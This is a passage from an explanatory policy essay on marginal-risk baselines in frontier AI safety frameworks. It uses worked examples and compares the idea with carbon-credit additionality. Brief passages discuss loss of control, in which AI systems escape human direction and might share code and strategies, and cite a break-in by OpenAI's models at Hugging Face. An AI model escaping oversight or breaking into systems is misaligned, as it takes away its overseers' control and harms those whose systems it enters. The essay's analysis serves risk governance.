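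A second argument, made in Anthropic's policy, is that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he founded the company on the theory that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist.

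Suppose two companies share the market equally, and the risk each imposes is proportional to its number of customers. The careful company would impose a yearly risk of 0.4% if it served everyone, and the careless one would impose 2%. With half the market each, they impose 0.2% and 1%, for a total of 1.2%.

| What the careful company does | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Stays, with its safeguards | 1.2% |
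| Leaves, and its customers move to the rival | 2.0% |
| Leaves, and its customers go without | 1.0% |
| Stays, but its competition makes the rival twice as risky | 2.2% |
| Stays, but lowers its safeguards to the rival's level | 2.0% |

The second row is Anthropic's argument. The fourth is the difficulty with it, which Amodei partly concedes when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's good influence outweighs this. As evidence, he reports that companies take more interest in an Anthropic safety practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei has an obvious stake in this claim. His report is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the influence outweighs the acceleration, because nobody can observe what the industry would be like without Anthropic.

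In the last row, the company that stays but matches its rival's safeguards does as much harm as if it had left. A good reason to stay in the market therefore does not justify weakening safeguards, at least for risks that grow with the number of customers. The 2026 policy is better than the 2025 one here because Anthropic now commits to keeping or improving its existing protections against weapons misuse whatever its rivals do.

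### Three facts about a rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company would have to show, before lowering its safeguards because of a rival, that the rival's model has crossed the same danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The first is hard because companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable. The second is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret, two different techniques may work equally well, and companies lack good ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

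These problems are smaller for models that anyone can download, since a company can test those for as long as it likes. Developers have also sometimes tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The objection is strongest when a rival keeps its model on its own servers behind safeguards it doesn't describe, as is the case for many leading models. Mistakes are also likely to favour weaker safeguards, because a company saves money if it concludes that its rival is careless.

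Even a company that gets the first two facts right can be wrong about the third. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon. Twenty of them know about a badly guarded model and use it. The other 80 try a famous model, whose safeguards stop 95% of them, so a total of 24 people get help. The company behind the famous model notices the badly guarded one, decides that its own safeguards make no difference, and relaxes them until they stop only half of the 80. Now 60 people get help. The company would have been right only if all 100 had known about the other model and found it easy to switch.

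Attackers may also gain from having both models. Williams and colleagues cite research that found people can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with any one of them.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and a rival's bad chatbot doesn't protect those users. Williams and colleagues think the approach is least suited to loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes human direction, because escaped systems might exchange code and strategies.

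### How several small risks add up

Even if every developer reports that it adds only a little risk, the total can be large. But adding the developers' risks together can overstate the total, because the risks may overlap. If ten developers each release a model that, on its own, would create a 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance may be less than 10%.

| How the risks relate | Total chance | Added by the tenth developer |
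|---|---|---|
| Independent, as with ten systems that might each escape | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| Fully overlapping, as with one attacker who could use any of the ten | 1.0% | Nothing |

The critics are right about the first row, where each developer can correctly report adding about one percentage point of risk while the group adds nearly ten. In the second row, adding up the individual risks gives 10%, ten times the actual risk. Real risks fall somewhere between, with misuse closer to the second row and loss of control closer to the first.

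Overlap lets all ten developers in the second row correctly report that they add nothing, since the attacker would use one of the other nine, but the attack would be impossible if none of them had released a model. Williams and colleagues compare this with a miner who works at five asbestos mines when exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each owner can argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. The GovAI brief suggests that an AI company could be especially exposed to liability if it recognized a danger, guarded against it and then relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had none.

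### Drifting baselines

The total can also grow through a series of releases. Suppose a company treats any increase below 0.25 percentage points as too small to matter, and each new model adds 0.2 points over the previous one. After ten models, the risk has risen by 2 points, though no release has broken the rule. If the company measured increases from a fixed starting year, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

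Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that common practices might help. A 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen put the underlying problem in its title, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

A fixed baseline year stops the drift but gets harder to use over time. A company that measures against the tools of 2021 must estimate what a novice could have done with only those tools, and each year fewer people have learned nothing from AI. A fixed year also makes almost every new model look dangerous, including one that adds nothing to what is already on the market.

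A rival baseline can also fall quickly. Suppose company A's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and company B's stop 95%. Company C then releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop 40%. If A and B followed OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, they couldn't go below 40%. But both could drop to 41%, and C alone would have set the standard for all three. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, because most of A's and B's customers don't use C's model. That protection depends entirely on the third fact, which is the hardest to establish.

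Williams and colleagues find this use of marginal risk unusual. They can't imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art, so an improvement by one company raises the standard for the next. Under the rival baseline, one careless developer can lower the standard for the others. The closest parallel in the brief is research on viruses, where a laboratory may add little risk by studying a virus that others already hold, but those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

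### Common limits on capability

By late 2026 both companies were calling for limits that would apply to every leading developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the site AI Today, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the limits. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, whereas under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do.

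Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and would pace development across the field. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a more detailed policy on pacing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise proposes that governments help by changing developers' incentives.

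A common limit still has a baseline, which is human ability. But a developer cannot lower that baseline by releasing a dangerous model, and does not have to assess a competitor's safeguards to know how good its own must be.

Both companies have also held back without such an agreement. Axios reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions weaken the claim that competition leaves a careful developer no choice, though a short pause puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage than an open-ended one.

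Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same worry applies to a common limit, since any capable developer outside it would let the others argue again that their own models add little risk. This is one reason he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

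## What the crediting record predicts for charging only added AI risk

AI companies' safety frameworks weigh added risk one decision at a time, with no common total. A regulator could turn the same idea into an accounting rule. It would set a risk budget, say a 1% chance a year that AI causes a catastrophe, and charge each developer's risk against it, leaving out the risk that would exist anyway. For developer i:

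charge = max(0, Rᵢ − Bᵢ)

Rᵢ is the yearly risk from the developer's own systems. Bᵢ is the risk that would supposedly exist without that developer, because its customers would use a rival's models or a rival would do the same research. The charge can't fall below zero.

A rule that charges only added AI risk subtracts a baseline that no one can observe, as the formula for carbon credits does. A factory that adds a tonne to its baseline earns one more credit, and a developer that adds 0.1 percentage points to its baseline uses 0.1 points less of its risk budget, so it can release a larger model or spend less on safeguards. The developer also knows more than the regulator about how far its models lead the competition, how easily its customers could switch and what it had planned to release.

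No scheme that charges only for added AI risk is in force. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The nearest proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the government cap each company's absolute risk, for example at 1% a month.

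Williams and colleagues compare marginal risk with aviation and asbestos. David Scott Krueger, in *marginal risk is bs*, compares it with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, where a second careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first. Neither mentions carbon credits, so applying the carbon record to a rule that charges only added AI risk is an inference. Salzman and Weisbach (2024) lend it some support in *The Additionality Double Standard*, where they argue that additionality is a problem whenever a government subsidizes an activity. A discount on a risk charge is worth money in much the same way as a subsidy, but a false discount also allows real harm, as a false carbon credit does under a cap.

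### Five developers and one budget

Suppose five developers each have a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their combined budget is 1%. Each claims that four-fifths of its risk would exist even without it, so the regulator subtracts a baseline of 0.4% and charges it 0.1%. The five charges total 0.5%, half the budget. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%.

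Whether the claims are true depends on what would happen if one developer left.

| After one developer leaves | Combined risk | Fall, in points | Its correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 1.99% | 0.49 | 0.49% |
| Rivals take on four-fifths of its risk | 2.38% | 0.10 | 0.10% |
| Rivals take on all of its risk | 2.48% | 0 | 0 |

If no rival would replace a company that stopped, the company's claimed discount is false, and accurate charges for all five would add up to 2.45%. If rivals would take on four-fifths of its work, every claim is correct, and if they would take on all of it, the claims understate the discount. In all three cases, the combined risk with all five in business is about 2.5%.

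In a carbon market, accurate baselines are enough to protect the cap, because each credit then matches a tonne of emissions that somebody avoided. They don't protect a risk budget when developers are charged only for added risk, because each developer subtracts the risk its rivals would create, the rivals do the same, and nobody is charged for the subtracted risk.

How much replacement to expect is an open question. Gan models three companies racing through the last stage before AI surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole period. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate. If one company slows its research to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals also cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The model's figures imply it would fall only to about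 61% if the rivals didn't slow down. So in this model the rivals replace none of the risk, and a company's presence adds more than its own risk because it pushes the others to go faster. But the model leaves out revenue from customers, who might move to a less careful company, and that is one of the main ways replacement would happen.

### How the charge would shrink

**Inflated baselines.** Russian chemical plants produced more waste after they dropped the caps on how much of it could earn credits. An AI developer could similarly raise its baseline by publishing an old model for anyone to download. If the regulator counts everything already on the market as part of the baseline, the developer pays for that release once, and its newer models then add less to what an attacker can already do. The developer could also raise its baseline just by forecasting that its rivals will be reckless. *Open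 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers already use several different baselines. Unless the regulator fixed one, each developer would have reason to pick whichever gave it the lowest charge.

Developers could also understate the risk with their AI in use, from which the baseline is subtracted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main objections to setting limits on estimated risk.

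**Selection.** A compulsory budget would stop developers from staying out, as owners of dirty factories and thinly stocked forests could. But selection would return if developers could choose how to calculate their discount. Suppose the true shares of risk that would exist anyway are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for the five developers. A uniform discount of 40%, the average, gives the correct ledger total of 1.5%. If developers may instead argue for their own figures, only the two above the average will do so, and the total falls to 1.2%, even if both tell the truth.

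The largest discounts would go to companies that follow closely behind others, or can claim that others follow closely behind them. A developer that releases a model in January, and persuades the regulator that a rival would have matched it by April, can count nine months of the year's risk as inevitable. If the year's risk is 0.5%, the developer pays for only 0.125%. If the rival would really have needed until October, the developer should have paid for 0.375%. The evidence for the rival's date is in its private plans, whereas researchers studying Indian wind farms could at least look at a neighbour that had gone ahead without credits.

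**Paid assessors.** Carbon project developers could choose a lenient auditor, and some may have done so in Joint Implementation. An AI assessor would depend more on each client. If there are only five companies to assess, an assessor that offends one risks losing a fifth of its potential clients. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and says it is hard to build an institution that can resist that pressure.

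**Small favourable inputs.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how added risk might be estimated for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, and takes the difference. An attack has several steps that must all work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps and the true chance is 60% at each, it succeeds 7.8% of the time. A developer that puts each step at 50% reports 3.1%. No single estimate looks outrageous, but the resulting risk is 2.5 times too low. A cookstove company that overstates five inputs by 20% each inflates its credits by the same factor.

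Subtracting a baseline magnifies errors further. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for yearly damage from cybercrime without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the true figure is $500 billion and AI raises damage to $550 billion, a developer that sets the baseline at $540 billion cuts the calculated added damage from $50 billion to $10 billion while staying well inside that range. Anterola and colleagues present most of their own inputs as assumptions for illustration. Their evidence is weakest on how much it helps to restrict access to a model, which is the number a developer would use to claim that its safeguards work.

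Baselines can become outdated. Forest developers in Brazil kept earning credits against old clearing rates after the government had reduced clearing. An AI developer could likewise be given a baseline of 0.4% while its rivals have poor safeguards. If the rivals then halve their risk, the baseline should fall to about 0.2% and the added risk the developer is charged for should rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, but this happens only if someone updates the baseline. The CDM left old baselines in place for up to ten years, which is too long for AI because much can change in a single year.

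Companies could also use each other's stale baselines to justify their own risk, with Company A citing B and B citing A. Some Ukrainian coal projects did something close to this when they passed the additionality test by citing similar projects that had already passed.

### Where AI differs from carbon

These predictions are less certain because regulating AI differs from crediting carbon in a few ways. The CDM's Executive Board had to judge thousands of projects, while an AI regulator would have perhaps three to ten leading companies to watch, by Krueger's count, and could keep staff inside each of them. But with so few companies, the regulator would have no group of similar ones to compare them with, and comparison groups exposed most of the false carbon credits.

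Nobody could resell a discount either, so there would be no buyers to push down both prices and standards, as there were for carbon credits. The damage would also be limited, because a discount can't exceed the risk the developer has admitted to, whereas a stove project could claim nine times its real emissions savings.

The discount would still be worth a lot. If the regulator split the 1% budget evenly among the five developers, each would have 0.2%. A developer with a risk of 0.5% would have to cut it by three-fifths or persuade the regulator that 0.3% would exist without it. For a company with billions in revenue at stake, persuading the regulator might look much cheaper. If developers could also sell unused shares of the budget, the discount would become a tradable credit.

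Reputation might restrain AI companies more than it restrained carbon developers, most of which the public had never heard of. Williams and colleagues think that an AI developer known for safety may win customers and staff, and that weakening safeguards could bring a public backlash. Scandals did eventually hurt the carbon market. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) studies companies that cut back or gave up offsetting around the scandals of 2023. But those scandals came more than a decade after the first doubtful credits, and they depended on outside researchers who could show that specific claims were false.

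An AI company would also suffer from a catastrophe it caused, unlike a wind farm owner with a false credit. This gives the company a real reason to be careful, but in Gan's model the three companies know this and race anyway, because each counts only about a third of the danger its speed creates and the whole benefit of arriving sooner.

The outlook is also worse for AI because errors would be harder to detect. Satellites eventually recorded how much forest stood, and researchers could compare that with the forecasts. A regulator can't count catastrophes that didn't happen. If the ledger in the example shows 0.5% a year when the truth is 2.5%, ten quiet years would be 95% likely if the ledger were right and 78% likely if it were wrong, so a decade without disaster would be very little evidence either way. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, provide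 evidence about a developer's own risk, but much less about what its rivals would have done without it. The AI Futures Project argues that assessments have to look forward, since checking afterwards is useless when one failure is irreversible.

Secrecy makes the baseline harder for AI developers to know, as well as harder for others to check. A forest owner who never intended to log knew the true baseline. An AI developer's baseline depends on its competitors' safeguards and release plans, which it has to guess, so it may sincerely believe a baseline that is far too high. A regulator with confidential filings from every company might know more than any of them, which was almost never the case in carbon crediting.

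### Repairing the baseline

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, describes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. If all five developers in the example used one, none could subtract the others' risk, and the ledger would show 2.5%. Subtracting the baseline would still rightly exclude dangers that predate all five, such as an attack by somebody with an ordinary laboratory. No developer could raise the baseline by publishing a model. Developers could still argue over its size, as the range for cybercrime shows, and it would get harder to estimate every year.

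Another is to cut every claimed baseline deliberately, as the Paris Agreement's crediting rules do. This is what such cuts would do to the five developers' claims:

| Rule | Charge per developer | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed baseline accepted in full | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| Baseline cut by 10% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| Baseline cut by 25% | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| Baseline cut by half | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| No baseline, all risk charged | 0.50% | 2.5% |

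Even if the claim is cut by a quarter, the developers are exactly within budget on paper, when they are really at two and a half times the budget. A cut like this can correct a modest error, but here the error makes up most of the claim.

Someone other than the developer could set the baseline. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes that the government accredit the firms that check AI companies and eventually assign one to each type of risk. Developers would still choose some of their own checkers but would also face audits they hadn't chosen. The AI Futures Project would have several assessors estimate each company's risk and take a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. If two assessors put a developer's risk at 0.5% and a lenient one puts it at 0.1%, the average is about 0.37%, compared with the 0.1% the developer would report if it were free to hire only the lenient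 one.

California set the baselines for its forest credits itself and still issued too many, so a government that sets baselines for AI risk could make the same mistake. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets*, a game-theory study of registries and developers, finds that a registry may prefer project-specific baselines even when they produce more false credits, and that corporate buyers typically share that preference. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could have a similar preference.

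The institutions are missing too. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals for regulation give far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors that the rest of the proposals depend on.

Joint liability could give rivals a reason to watch each other. A proposal in Lawfare would make all the leading companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Under a counterfactual charge, A gains if C looks reckless, because that raises A's baseline. Joint liability gives A a reason to report C's recklessness, because A may have to pay for it. But this works only if courts, companies and money survive the disaster.

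### Charging everything, and what that costs

The simplest rule charges Rᵢ in full, without subtracting a baseline. Developers would still report what they think would happen without them, but in a separate column that doesn't reduce the charge. In the example, the regulator would see 2.5% against a budget of 1%, and would have to make each developer cut its risk to about 0.2%. Inflating the baseline would no longer lower the charge automatically, though developers would still have a reason to do it if officials used the separate column when granting exceptions.

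Even a charge on a developer's full risk can depend on what its rivals do, depending on how it measures risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that multiplies a model's training computation by its autonomy and its reach, with a minimum for reach so that no advanced model counts as harmless just because its developer keeps it isolated. Calculating this score doesn't require guessing what would happen without the developer. But the score measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so if a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, every older model's score halves, although none of them has become any safer.

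A full charge also would not cover dangers that nobody has identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave nine of twelve companies a score of zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks.

Charging developers for all their risk can also be too strict where risks overlap. If the same attacker could use any of the five models, the combined risk may be only 0.5%, and a regulator that added up the five figures would demand deep cuts even though the combined risk was within budget. It would be better to estimate the combined risk and divide that among the developers. Developers would then argue that their risks overlap heavily, but the dispute would be over one industry-wide estimate based on everyone's data, rather than five private baselines.

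A more serious drawback of a full charge is that it could keep out a safer company. Suppose two developers with a risk of 0.5% each fill the 1% budget, and a newcomer with a risk of 0.1% would take half the customers of one of them. If that developer's risk fell in proportion to its customers, the total would fall to 0.85%, but the newcomer can't enter because the budget is full. The counterfactual charge would be zero, so the newcomer could enter. A regulator could get most of that benefit without relying on a forecast, by admitting the newcomer provisionally and lowering the older company's allowance as its customers leave.

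A commenter on Krueger's post gives a more extreme version. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and, if it does, a 10% chance of having made it safe. The first such AI decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. If the third developer instead had a 50% chance of making its AI safe, the chance of disaster would fall to about 76%. It would need only about a 19% chance, compared with its rivals' 10%, to bring the risk below the two-developer level.

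This is the best argument for counting what would happen otherwise, and a rule that ignored it could make the world more dangerous. But the argument rests entirely on the developer's opinion of its own competence, and every developer would readily call itself competent. The calculation also assumes that a third company doesn't make the other two hurry, and Krueger thinks it might.

Some risk would also move beyond the regulator's reach, just as protecting one forest can send loggers to another. The AI Futures Project would set its cap at the level the United States could achieve alone, and might loosen it if China sped up. The rule would then depend again on a guess about a rival, but the government would make one guess for every company, so no developer could use it to gain on another. All of them would still gain from a looser cap, so they would share an interest in overstating China's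 progress.
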